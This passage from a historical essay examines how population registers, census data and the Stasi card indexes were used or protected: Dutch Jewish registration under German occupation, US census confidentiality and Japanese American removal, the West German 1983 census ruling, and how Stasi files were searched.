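These rules would have prevented some of the benefits described above. Andhra Pradesh reduced fraud by checking people's fingerprints itself, and English parishes used the registers to settle disputes with each other. Under them, a person could still show an official his own entry, but the official could not search for duplicates or for entries for people who did not exist. An independent registry might resist a government that wanted to misuse its files, but it could do little against an occupying army.

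## The Dutch population register under German occupation

When Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch officials already had a card for every resident. According to Tammes (2009) in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, each municipality had to keep a population register from 1850, a continuously updated list of named residents. People had to tell the town hall when they moved or married. Clerks recorded these changes in bound books at first, later on loose family cards, and from 1938 on a separate card for each person. The cards also showed religion, which municipalities commonly recorded and which was included in the census every ten years. Jacob Lentz, a civil servant, headed the national inspectorate that supervised the registers.

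Before the war nobody had to carry identity papers, according to the Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. Lentz designed an identity card that everyone aged fifteen or over had to obtain in 1941 and carry at all times from January 1942. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* describes its photograph, fingerprint and unique number, and Kenyon College notes that it also had three watermarks. The register made forgery harder still, because an official who doubted a card could look up the name at the town hall.

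### From town-hall cards to deportation lists

The Germans first planned to have officials extract a separate list of Jews from the existing registers, without requiring anything from Jews themselves. Lentz talked them out of it. The cards recorded only who belonged to a Jewish congregation, whereas the Nazi definition depended on grandparents, and tracing everyone's grandparents through older registers would take years. He also warned that the German security police lacked the expertise to maintain such a list. Even with this register, the occupiers had to collect more information to find out what they wanted to know.

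In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their municipality. Lentz wrote the detailed rules. Each person filled in a twenty-question form, which clerks compared with the personal card. The clerks then marked the cards of those classed as Jewish with a J and attached a clip so that colleagues could find them quickly. The inspectorate told 324 of the 526 municipalities that sent in forms that there were errors or omissions, and the municipalities soon corrected them. Lentz rented a Hollerith machine, which tabulated punched cards, to help count the results.

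*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered. The Germans classed 140,001 of them as Jewish. Most of these had three or four Jewish grandparents, but two were enough for someone who belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse. Almost no one refused to register. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) points out that most people's acquaintances knew they were Jewish, that town halls had usually recorded their religion already, and that in early 1941 they could hardly have foreseen what the Germans would do.

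The inspectorate copied the forms into two national card files. One went to the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, the German office that selected people for deportation. The copying took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body through which the Germans carried out their measures. The security police would not wait, so from January 1941 they had municipalities, province by province, hand over their own lists of Jewish inhabitants. They asked again in 1942 because some addresses were out of date. Most provinces received the order in June and had to supply an alphabetical list in German, in five copies, by 15 July, the day the first transport to the extermination camps left.

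Most of the register's reading cost therefore fell on Dutch clerks and Jewish typists. The Germans had to supply little more than orders.

The Germans could also use the files to check what people said about themselves. According to the 1941 forms, 18,886 of those classed as Jewish had a non-Jewish husband or wife. Such a marriage later became a ground for exemption from deportation. The inspectorate distrusted this number because many people had misunderstood the questions. In September 1942 the Germans made these couples declare their marriages again, and by late November only about 9,500 people had done so. Tammes thinks that without the earlier registration and count, the Germans might have exempted thousands more.

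### Why so few survived

Only 27 per cent of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands survived the occupation. In Belgium about 60 per cent of 66,000 survived, and in France about 75 per cent of 320,000. Some older work put the Belgian figure lower, including *Gif laten wij niet voortbestaan* (Croes and Tammes, 2004), which gave about 45 per cent. Historians have found the Dutch figure hard to explain because antisemitism was comparatively weak in the Netherlands.

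The historian J. C. H. Blom offered an influential explanation in the late 1980s. He pointed to the strength of the SS and of committed Austrian Nazis in the German administration, and to the country's dense population, few forests and lack of a friendly border. But Croes reads him as emphasizing the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy most, especially the nearly complete register and the hard-to-forge identity card. Belgium and France had less efficient registers and a stronger tradition of evading the authorities.

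However, the Germans had lists of Jews in Belgium and France too. Belgian municipalities built a separate Jewish register, and Antwerp hired forty extra staff and updated its cards daily. French police arrested almost 13,000 people in the Paris region in July 1942, using names and addresses from French files. The French records had gaps. For instance, only married people had to give an address on the registration form, and typing errors made some provincial entries unclear. Tammes doubts that these gaps could be a major reason for the higher survival rate in France.

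In *General Introduction Part II*, written for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller put more weight on who controlled the police. The French government at Vichy helped with mass arrests in the summer of 1942, then suspended them in September after protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States. The German police in France could not use any of the thirty German trains available for October. In the Netherlands, the SS and police chief Hanns Rauter had about 4,700 German policemen and had also taken command of the Dutch police.

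In both Belgium and the Netherlands, about half of those who received a written summons for deportation ignored it. In Belgium, violent round-ups in August and September 1942 then drove most of the remaining Jews into hiding, as resistance groups were beginning to organize hiding places. Griffioen and Zeller say that comparable Dutch networks formed about eight months later. In the meantime, the Germans in the Netherlands handed out temporary exemptions, which covered as many as 46,000 people in December 1942. People with an exemption tended to stay at their registered addresses, where the police could collect them once the exemption expired.

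Croes disputes part of this account. Most of the exemptions went to people in Amsterdam, yet survival was also low in many other towns, and large numbers of Dutch Jews were already hiding in 1942. But if Griffioen and Zeller are even partly right, the Dutch and Belgian lists could have been equally good when they were made and still have led to very different results, because an address is little use to the police once the person has left it.

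### Survival from town to town

Croes and Tammes tested the usual explanations by comparing places within the Netherlands. They searched archives for lists that municipalities had made for the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and found usable ones for 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish inhabitants. These lists covered 126,619 people. They compared the lists with *In Memoriam*, a book that names the Dutch Jews who died without a known grave.

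They matched people by computer, using date of birth and the first two letters of each name. A match meant the person had died, and they counted everyone else as a survivor, so a single typing error could lead them to count a victim as a survivor. The resulting national survival rate was 29.6 per cent, against 27.1 per cent from a separate calculation based on deportation records. The overestimate is small, and they found no sign that the errors were concentrated in particular towns.

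Survival varied widely between places whose town halls had registered their Jewish inhabitants in the same way. In Winschoten, 12 per cent of the 430 Jews survived, and in Zeist, 67 per cent of the 229. The rate was 19 per cent in Winterswijk and 59 per cent in nearby Aalten. In Amsterdam, where more than half of the country's Jews lived, it was 25 per cent.

To explain the differences, Croes and Tammes analysed the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish inhabitants. Fewer people survived where more local policemen were pro-German, which they measured by how many lost their jobs in the post-war purge. More survived where there were many Catholics, and where there were many Jewish converts to Christianity, probably because converts knew people who could hide others. Whether the mayor was a Dutch Nazi made no significant difference once they took other factors into account. That fits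 their finding that every municipal administration followed the registration rules, whoever was in charge.

Croes thinks historians have paid too little attention to the hunt for people in hiding. In Amsterdam, the Kolonne Henneicke, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties. After allowing for the size of the Jewish population, the security police there were about ten times as successful at catching Jews in hiding as those in Maastricht. In the province of Utrecht, a loosely supervised group of Dutch detectives did most of the hunting, and they let many people go, sometimes for money. About half of the province's Jews survived.

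The statistical evidence on these police units is mixed. Survival was lower in the district with the most violent security police than in the moderately violent districts, but not significantly lower than in the least violent ones. Survival was also lower where the police were moderately active in hunting people than where they were most active. Croes suggests that the police may have hunted hardest where ordinary deportations had been less successful.

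The hunt for Jews in hiding also cannot explain most of the difference in survival rates between the Netherlands and Belgium. By Croes's estimates, at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands, and the police caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium about 30,000 hid, and the police caught at most 8,240. If the Dutch and German police had caught nobody in hiding and those 12,000 had survived, the Dutch survival rate would have risen from 27 to about 36 per cent, still far below Belgium's 60. The true number caught may be several thousand higher, but that would not close the gap.

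The larger difference is that nearly half of Belgium's Jews hid, compared with about a fifth in the Netherlands. Most Dutch victims were people whom the Germans summoned, fetched from home or collected from labour camps, hospitals and orphanages. To find those living at home, the police relied on addresses from the register.

### Registration across occupied Europe

In 2009 Tammes tested whether the registration of Jews was related to the percentage killed in 21 countries and regions that Germany or its allies controlled. He put each into one of three categories: full registration before the deportations and killings, partial or later registration, and no registration.

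Areas with less registration tended to have a larger share of people killed, the opposite of what we would expect if registration had helped the killers. Each step from full registration towards none went with a rise of 10.6 percentage points in the share killed. This trend was not statistically significant ($p = 0.196$). Chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five.

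The share of Jews killed varied widely even among places that had registered everyone in advance, from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in the Greek town of Kavala, under Bulgarian occupation. Denmark had no registration, and more than 90 per cent of its Jews survived. The Germans raided Jewish community offices in Copenhagen for names and addresses but found little. After someone leaked the date of the planned arrests, resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. In the other unregistered areas for which Tammes had figures, all in eastern Europe, the Germans and their helpers killed at least 90 per cent of Jews.

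The killings in the Baltic states, Belarus and Ukraine show that the Germans did not need a population register to murder Jews on a mass scale. German killing squads and local collaborators shot most of the more than two million victims there in or near their home towns, often without any list. Neighbours and local police pointed people out, and many Jews lived close together. In the Lithuanian city of Vilnius, the Germans demanded a list of Jewish residents and never got one, but they forced Jews into a ghetto anyway.

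The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether registration was useful. In western Europe the Germans governed through existing officials and wanted to avoid unrest, so they registered people and deported them in stages. In much of the east they killed openly, with local help, and needed paperwork less. Because the most violent occupations often did not use registers, a comparison that leaves out the type of occupation will make registers look less dangerous than they were. Tammes used no other explanatory variable. Most of his death rates came from a book published in 1979, and he says readers might dispute both the rates and his categories.

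The sample is also small, and working back from the published p-value gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −6 to +27 points for each step. At the lower end, full registration would have raised the share killed by about twelve points compared with none. The data therefore cannot rule out a substantial harmful effect, even before allowing for differences between east and west.

Tammes considers the variation among Dutch municipalities a stronger argument against the idea that registration lowered survival. The municipalities all kept the same kind of register and all cooperated, yet their survival rates were very different. But because they all kept the same kind of register, comparing them cannot measure the effect of registration. If registration lowered survival by 20 percentage points everywhere, then without it 32 per cent would have survived in Winschoten instead of 12,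 and 87 per cent in Zeist instead of 67. The gap between the two towns would be 55 points either way, and the study can measure only that gap. Measuring the effect would require some Dutch towns that had not registered their Jewish residents, and there were none.

Croes therefore goes too far when he concludes from the local variation that near-complete registration cannot explain the low national survival rate. The variation does show that registration didn't determine whether a person survived. In Zeeland, where officials began making lists as early as June 1940, 56 per cent of the small Jewish population survived, the highest rate of any province.

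The same 2009 article contains good evidence that the register was useful. Tammes writes that registration seems partly responsible for the high Dutch death toll, because most people were summoned or seized by police at their registered address. He thinks the Amsterdam map of Jewish residents that Scott discusses was so deadly because the city's police, under a collaborating chief, went out in the evenings with the addresses and took thousands of people from their homes.

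The evidence as a whole fits a record that was useful to the Germans without being necessary. How useful it was remains unknown.

### Attacks on the records

The Dutch resistance thought the register was worth destroying. On 27 March 1943, nine members of a group that forged identity cards entered the Amsterdam registry dressed as police officers and overpowered the guards. They piled up papers from the filing cabinets, poured a flammable liquid over them and set off explosives. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* reports that only 15 per cent of the data was completely lost. The confusion was more useful, because officials could not use the archive for a long time, and officials in touch with the resistance added false entries. An informer betrayed the group, and the Germans executed twelve people, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population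 Registry of Amsterdam*.

Even if the attack had succeeded completely, it would have destroyed only one set of records. The Zentralstelle had held its own card file since October 1941, and the police had the lists from 1942. Between the attack and the end of July 1943, the Germans deported tens of thousands more people from the Netherlands.

Forgers faced the same problem. In December 1943 a resistance agent telegraphed the Dutch intelligence office in London to ask for the inspectorate's building in The Hague to be bombed. According to TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp*, he explained that lasting forgery was impossible while the inspectorate held copies of the cards. British aircraft destroyed the building, a mansion called Kleykamp, on 11 April 1944, killing about 60 people, most of them employees. The Anne Frank House says the raid made it much easier to forge cards and look after people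 in hiding. But the Germans had largely finished deporting the Jews by August 1943.

### Records under a new ruler

Repurposing is the use of records for a purpose other than the one officials collected them for. The Dutch built their register for ordinary administration, and the German occupiers took it over intact. Governments can also repurpose their own records, as the United States did with its census during the same war, but in the Netherlands the change of ruler also removed the old restraints. The senior civil servants who stayed behind when the cabinet fled to London objected at first that the constitution and international law forbade discrimination by race or religion, but under German pressure they soon began to cooperate. In March 1942, as EHRI recounts, Rauter told the head of the Interior Ministry that Jews no longer came under the authority of the Dutch civil service. The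 ministry head protested in private but stayed in office, and the town halls kept supplying lists.

The Germans also inherited clerks who knew how to use the register and a population used to answering official questions. This saved them years of work, but they still needed police to act on the information. How much harm the records did depended on the police, and on whether people could leave their registered addresses before the police arrived. In October 1942 the German police in France had lists and trains, but they could not carry out the deportations they had planned without French cooperation. They met no comparable refusal in the Netherlands.

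After the liberation, the Dutch government destroyed the registration forms that had survived the bombing. In April 1946 it also told municipalities to send in the personal cards marked with a J. It destroyed these cards, and clerks replaced them with unmarked ones. But many town halls had kept copies of the lists they made for the German police, and some of these were still in the archives when Croes and Tammes looked for them half a century later.

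## Census confidentiality in the United States and West Germany

The Constitution of the United States requires a census every ten years because each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives depends on its population. People let the government count them, and in return their state gains representation in Congress, but this exchange never benefited everyone equally. The original text excluded "Indians not taxed" from the count, and in 1940 Japanese immigrants counted towards California's seats although the law barred them from becoming citizens and so from voting.

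Congress also wanted to know people's ages, occupations and birthplaces, but nobody gains representation by answering such questions. Officials eventually promised that the answers would not harm the people who gave them. The American promise failed in 1942. West Germany made a similar promise for its planned 1983 census, but its highest court found the promise too weak and strengthened it.

### How Americans got the promise

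The promise of census confidentiality was first made to businesses. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces it to late nineteenth-century statisticians, who thought companies would report honestly only if regulators, tax collectors and competitors could not see their answers. In the early 1900s, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the Census Bureau to show manufacturers' returns to officials investigating large corporations. The census director refused, and the cabinet supported him.

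President Taft extended the assurance to everyone in 1910, proclaiming that the census had "nothing to do with taxation, with army or jury service". But the census law protected only businesses. During the First World War, officials used people's 1910 answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that a proclamation was not law. In 1922 the census director admitted that the bureau regularly gave tax officials the ages of children, to help enforce a tax on firms that used child labour. Both uses broke Taft's promise, though many people would approve of the second.

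A 1929 law closed the gap in earlier protections. Officials could use census answers only for statistics, only sworn census employees could see individual returns, and "in no case" could anyone use the information to the detriment of the person it concerned. Americans answered the 1940 census under these rules.

### Tables in 1942 and names in 1943

*Discussion*, by the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, uses government archives to reconstruct what happened next. In the late 1930s, the FBI complained that the Census Bureau kept refusing it information about people under investigation. The Justice Department drafted a bill to give the FBI and military intelligence access. The census director, William Austin, opposed it, and the administration dropped the idea early in 1940 because it would have discouraged people from answering the coming census and it was an election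 year.

Austin had to retire in 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to lift the restriction within days of taking over. A bill to do so passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, Capt proposed an executive order instead, without success. He then arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, a large package of emergency legislation. The act became law in late March 1942 and let the secretary of commerce give other agencies individual census answers for use in the war.

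By then the bureau had helped the army without releasing any names. Seltzer and Anderson (2001) report in *The Dark Side of Numbers* that it published its first special table on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor. In January it produced figures for each census tract, a small district within a city or county. In late February it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the army, and it supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. Capt told Dedrick by telegram not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". The army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and the government held about 120,000 people in camps.

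Seltzer and Anderson call such small-area tables mesodata, to distinguish them from macrodata, which are totals for large areas such as states, and microdata, which are records about individuals. The boundary between macrodata and mesodata depends on how the data are used. A total for a small village may be enough to send soldiers there, but a total for Los Angeles is not.

Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, explained to LAist, in *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, that the tables identified no individual but showed the army which blocks to go to. The army could also use the counts to plan. If the table for a district showed 300 people of Japanese ancestry, the army would know roughly how many buses and beds it needed, and if only 280 people reported for removal, it would know that about twenty were missing. To find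 out who they were, it would need names, and at a hearing in March 1942 a senator described how the army could compare its list of evacuees with the names and addresses in the census.

Named census records would have been less useful than the Dutch population register, because the addresses were two years old. The army could probably have removed most families without the tables, since it posted public orders for them to report and many lived in well-known neighbourhoods. The tables made the operation quicker and harder to evade, though nobody has measured by how much.

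They may also have been illegal. They identified nobody, so they satisfied the rule on publication. But officials used them to the detriment of the people described in them, which the 1929 law forbade. Seltzer and Anderson write that there was general agreement by 2001 that the bureau had violated the spirit of the law, if not the letter.

The only documented release of names of Japanese Americans came later and was unrelated to the removal from the West Coast. On 4 August 1943 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list had 79 people according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), and 76 according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment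 Of Japanese, Researchers Say*. The Secret Service, which was part of the Treasury, said it was worried about the president's safety. A man on a train to an internment camp had reportedly talked of killing Roosevelt, but that was seventeen months earlier, and he had since been in hospital with schizophrenia.

Seltzer thinks the fast response suggests that the bureau had done this before. That is plausible, but the speed is weak evidence, since the bureau could have quickly answered a cabinet member's request for a few dozen names even the first time. The researchers found five later requests from law-enforcement and surveillance agencies, none about Japanese Americans, and no record of similar lists for other regions. It is still unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list.

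The release was legal in 1943, but the Census Bureau denied for decades that it had ever provided names. It had kept no record of the release. Anderson and Seltzer found the memos 64 years later in the files of the bureau's parent department.

### The American rules since the war

Congress restored confidentiality in 1947, and since 1954 the rules have been in Title 13 of the US Code. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that investigators could demand a company's own copies of its census forms, and Congress overrode the decision by statute the next year. A 1976 law then removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers, as Anderson notes.

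These laws protect individual records but leave small-area tables available. In 2004 the public learned that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation that Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". The bureau replied, correctly, that the figures were already public, but a table can guide a police operation whether or not it is published.

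Census answers are also a smaller part of what the government knows than they were in 1940. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another (Executive Order 14243), with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. In April the Treasury agreed to let immigration officers request the addresses of certain people from tax records. In June the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. A federal judge halted the sharing of tax addresses in November 2025. In February 2026, as the litigation continued, the IRS acknowledged in court that it had improperly disclosed some people's information.

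The 2025 order applies only as far as existing law allows, so Title 13 still protects census answers from it. Other federal records have weaker protection. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies but exempts any "routine use" that an agency has announced and considers compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records. An official who wants someone's current address needs the census less if tax and benefit records are available.

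### The West German boycott

The West German parliament approved a census law in March 1982 without controversy. Early in 1983 a boycott movement spread across the country, and by March its Hamburg office counted 400 local groups. *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (Frohman, 2012) cites a government survey from that autumn in which 45 per cent disagreed that everyone should complete the form. Even among supporters of the governing conservatives, 31 per cent disagreed.

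The questions were fairly harmless, and there were fewer than in the 1970 census. Many protesters compared the census with Nazi record-keeping, but Frohman argues that computers were a more direct cause of the protests. The police had set up a national computer system in 1972, and the government had planned to combine the local population registers into a national one. People could now imagine officials linking a routine answer, such as an address, to everything else the state knew about them.

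The protesters objected most to section 9 of the law, which set out who could receive the answers. Municipalities could use them to correct their population registers. Ministries and local governments could receive individual records without names, but an office that already had a person's address and age could often work out whose record it was.

A young man might have registered in West Berlin, where residents were exempt from the draft, but lived in Hamburg. If he answered the census truthfully, Hamburg could correct its register, and the register office could pass his new address to other authorities. The law forbade using the information against him, but officials could hardly be expected to forget what they had learned. Munich offered census takers a bonus for finding unregistered residents, and doubled it for foreigners.

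Some opponents challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court suspended the census in April 1983, two weeks before it was due to start, and gave its final ruling in December.

### From uncertainty to self-censorship

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* starts from the premise that computers had enabled officials to store personal data indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with data from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile. The person concerned could not properly check whether the profile was accurate or how it was used.

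As a result, people cannot tell what others know about them. The court thought that this uncertainty alone could restrict their freedom, even if nobody misused the data. Someone who thinks the state may record and keep any unusual behaviour will try not to stand out. For example, the judges said that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at a political meeting might stay away and so give up a constitutional right.

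Finally, a democracy depends on its citizens taking part, so if many stay away, everyone loses, including people with nothing to hide. The court concluded that the constitution's protection of human dignity and free personal development must include a right to decide, in principle, about the disclosure and use of one's own data. It called this right informational self-determination.

The court's argument is weak where it claims that uncertainty leads people to censor themselves. It offered no measurements and relied on its judgment of how people are likely to behave. Tens of thousands of people joined the boycott, a public protest against state surveillance. This may count against the claim, but people frightened into silence would not have been visible in the protests. Some people had good reason to be cautious, because the authorities had been investigating the political loyalty of applicants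 for government jobs since the early 1970s.

The court said that the right does not give people absolute control over information about themselves, because they live in a community. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, if a clear law permits it and the restriction goes no further than necessary. The legislature must also provide safeguards in how offices are organized and how they handle data.

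### Purpose limitation and the separation of statistics

The court then treated two kinds of data differently. When the state requires people to give information under their own names, for instance for taxes or benefits, the legislature must specify precisely what officials may use it for. Under this rule, called purpose limitation, officials may collect only what the specified purpose requires and may not use the data for anything else, even to help another authority. They also may not store named data for purposes still to be decided.

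The court saw that the rule would make a census pointless, because nobody can foresee every question planners will want to answer with population figures. It therefore let the state use statistical data for many purposes and instead required it to keep the data away from officials who make decisions about individuals. Statistical offices must keep the answers secret, store names and addresses separately and delete them as soon as possible. Other authorities may then receive anonymous results.

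The tax office may keep names with its records but use them only for tax purposes, while the statistical office may study almost anything but must remove the names. Section 9 allowed records with names to be used for a wide range of purposes. The court struck down the rules that let municipalities correct their registers with census data and let ministries and local governments receive individual records. It considered the ban on using the answers against people inadequate, because register offices had to share their data with other authorities and nobody could predict where the information would end up.

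The court upheld most of the rest, including the questions and the duty to answer them. It also said that people would stop answering truthfully if they did not trust the statistical offices. American statisticians had made much the same argument a century earlier.

Purpose limitation restrains officials more than parliament, which can add a purpose by passing a new law. That law has to be clear and proportionate, and the court can review it. But a government that wants to use old data for something new will usually say that the public interest is overriding.

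### The census of 1987

The government wrote a new law, passed in November 1985, to meet the court's requirements. By the count in May 1987, the country had gone seventeen years without a census. The Los Angeles Times reported in *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time* that nobody knew whether the population was 61 million or 60 million.

The Green Party supported a second boycott, but it won much less middle-class support. Cities fined people who refused, and in October the Constitutional Court declined to hear new complaints. The civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, in *Volkszählung 1987* (1988), counted more than a million people who still had not returned their forms early in 1988. By that spring, Frohman writes, most cities reported refusal rates below 1 per cent. Officials could fill in the missing people from the population registers, which allowed the interior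 minister to claim nearly complete participation.

That figure is a poor measure of how many people trusted the census, because many complied only to avoid the fines and an unknown number gave false answers on purpose. The count was still useful because it found well over 100,000 more people in West Berlin than the city's registers had indicated, and they needed housing and schools.

The safeguards worked less well than the court had intended. Frohman, citing reports by state data-protection commissioners, writes that local offices widely and deliberately ignored the precautions for handling forms. However, the ban on using census answers to correct the registers remained in force, and statisticians still could not pass named data to administrators. The court did allow transfers in the other direction. In 2018 it upheld the 2011 census, in which statisticians took much of their information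 from the population registers.

### Why one promise failed

The American promise was part of an ordinary law, and Congress removed it by adding one section to a long emergency bill. The West German promise now has a constitutional basis, so a government that wants to abandon it must persuade the court or amend the constitution, which requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament.

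West Germans went to court before they had answered any questions, and if they had lost, they could still have refused to answer and paid a fine. Japanese Americans had already answered in 1940, under a promise of confidentiality that Congress changed two years later, and they could not take their answers back.

Japanese Americans also had few allies. The 1940 census counted about 127,000 people of Japanese ancestry on the mainland, roughly one American in a thousand, and many of them could not vote. The West German census affected everybody, including conservative voters and lawyers who knew how to bring a constitutional complaint. As with birth registration in South Africa, the rules better protected people who had political influence.

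The most obvious difference is that the United States was at war, while West Germany in 1983 was at peace. The West German court had to weigh privacy against better town planning, not against fear of invasion. American judges in 1942 also had the power to protect Japanese Americans, but they upheld the removal. Nobody knows whether West German judges would have done better in a comparable crisis, so these two cases don't show that constitutional courts are more reliable than legislatures at keeping promises of confidentiality.

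The war was only part of the explanation. The decision to lift confidentiality also depended partly on who ran the Census Bureau, and the government could replace him. Capt was already trying to lift it six months before Pearl Harbor, while Austin had successfully defended it after war broke out in Europe. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, had wanted census records but did not think that security justified mass removal.

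It is also harder to show that a confidentiality promise was kept than that it was broken. For more than sixty years there was no proof that the Census Bureau had given names to the Secret Service. If a West German statistical office had secretly passed on names in 1987, the evidence might also be in another agency's files.

Deleting names protects people better in a future emergency than any rule about who may see them, because a later government cannot obtain records that no longer exist. Seltzer and Anderson warn that governments set legal safeguards aside in a crisis. They describe a survey whose organizers kept the answers and the names in separate files and sent the only key linking the two abroad, where domestic courts could not reach it. The US government, by contrast, kept the 1940 census returns with their names and published them in 2012.

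Even deletion would protect Germans only from misuse of the census. Their municipalities still keep population registers, and a government looking for particular people would start there.

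## The Stasi archive in East Germany

In 1983, while West Germans were arguing about what a census might reveal, East Germany's secret police were keeping files on millions of people. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, worked for the ruling communist party, the Socialist Unity Party (SED), from 1950 until mass protests brought the party down in 1989. It was an intelligence service, a secret police force and a criminal investigation agency in one, and its victims could not take it to court.

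By 1989 the Stasi employed 91,000 people in a country of 16.4 million. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012) gives the ratio as one employee for every 180 citizens, while the KGB had one for every 595 Soviet citizens. Another 189,000 people secretly informed on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

The surviving files fill 111 kilometres of shelves, according to *About the Archives*, a guide by the BStU, the agency that ran the archive until 2021. The Stasi had already archived a little under half of this material, and the rest was still in its officers' rooms when the protesters arrived. The German government's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026) puts the total at about 1.4 billion pages.

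### From a name to a file

An officer who wanted to know about somebody filled in a search slip and sent it to Department XII, which ran the central card indexes and the archive. Clerks there looked for the name in an index called F 16. They kept it in phonetic order, with Maier, Meier and Meyer together, so they could find a name even if the officer had only heard it. The card listed a birth date, an address and an occupation. If the Stasi was running a case on the person, or using them as an informant, the card usually also had a registration number, such as IV 1192/64.

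The clerks could then look up that number in another index, F 22, which they kept in numerical order. The F 22 card gave the type of case, its code name, and the unit and officer in charge. For a closed case, the cards gave the file's place in the archive, and the department could lend out the file or summarize it.

The Bundesarchiv (2025), the federal archive that now holds the files, explains that the Stasi split the indexes to keep secrets from its own staff. F 16 showed people's real names but usually not whether they were targets or informants. F 22 showed the type of case but no real names. Someone with only one index could not use it to identify the informants. But many questions therefore took two searches, and archivists still have to make both.

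Normally only one unit at a time could have an active registration for a person, according to a guide to Stasi terminology by the Bundesarchiv. Before opening a case, an officer had to check whether another unit had already registered the person. This kept units from interfering with each other's operations and brought the information about a person together in one place.

A surveillance plan from 1986, which the archive has published online as Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zur bevorstehenden Abnahme des Transferpressenkomplexes durch VW Audi Ingolstadt*, gives an example of such checks. Two electricians, two fitters, two machine setters and a foreman from Audi were coming to Erfurt to inspect factory presses that their company had bought. Ten days before they arrived, an officer planned to have all seven checked in the central card indexes and the main computer database, and with the office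 that handled a database shared with the Soviet bloc and the department that watched the economy. He also assigned two informants to the visit and considered others who might get to know the guests in their free time.

### Where labour ran short

The indexes made it easy to look up a name, but other searches still took a lot of work. Suppose an officer wanted to find everyone who had mentioned a particular banned book. If nobody had indexed the files by book, somebody would have to read them. Reading 1.4 billion pages at a page a minute would take all 91,000 employees 32 eight-hour days, and they would have to start again for the next question of this kind.

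The cost of employing readers therefore limited what a secret police force could do with its archive. It could read closely about people it already suspected, but it had to leave most of the other pages unread. A language model can now do much of this reading for a small fraction of that cost.

The Stasi did have ways to search by characteristics, including edge-notched cards. Each card had a row of holes along its edge, and each hole stood for an attribute. If a person had that attribute, a clerk cut the hole open into a notch. To search for an attribute, the clerk pushed a needle through its hole in a stack of cards and lifted the needle, and the notched cards dropped out. The method worked only for attributes that somebody had chosen in advance and taken the time to notch.

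Card indexes and paper files remained fundamental to the end, as Stasi-Mediathek notes, even though the Stasi began introducing computers in the late 1960s. Its main database of people, events and vehicles didn't start running until 1981, after about ten years of preparation. By the end of November 1989 the database covered 1.32 million people, whereas the central card index covered about six million.

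The Stasi also seems to have been short of staff where it collected information. Its 218 county offices, together with a few offices at sites such as power stations, employed about 11,000 people, or 12 per cent of its staff. Yet the county offices ran half of all informants and about 60 per cent of the surveillance cases against individuals and groups, according to Stasi-Mediathek. That is eight or nine informants per employee, counting employees who never met an informant. An officer had to meet each informant, write a report on the meeting and decide whether any of it mattered. Many of the staff outside these offices did other work, such as guarding politicians and checking passports.

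In October 1989, the Stasi had 2,192 officers opening mail. From the 1970s it had increasingly used machines to open and reseal envelopes, but a person still had to read the letters.

Jedlitschka writes that the Stasi's system for managing information "worked extremely well right up to the very end", rejecting the common claim that the Stasi had more data than it could handle. He gives no figures for how long searches took or how many reports went unread. But the name indexes clearly worked, because archivists still rely on them. Between July 2023 and June 2025, archivists handled about 364,500 searches for individuals, very often starting with F 16 and F 22.

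The claim is more plausible for questions about subjects. By mid-2025, after more than thirty years of work, archivists had made 97.6 per cent of the files searchable by person but only about 40 per cent by subject. Stasi officers looking for a pattern across thousands of files would have had similar trouble. So the Stasi could usually find its records on a named person, but it was much worse at finding people it had no reason to look up. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi from 1957, did not accept such limits and told officers in 1981 that they had to find out everything.

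### What the files were for

Many people were in the index because of a routine security check, and the Bundesarchiv's *Access for Private Individuals* warns applicants that the Stasi often made only one card. Some people had files of more than a hundred volumes. Officers used the files to recruit informants, to watch suspected opponents and to prepare political trials.

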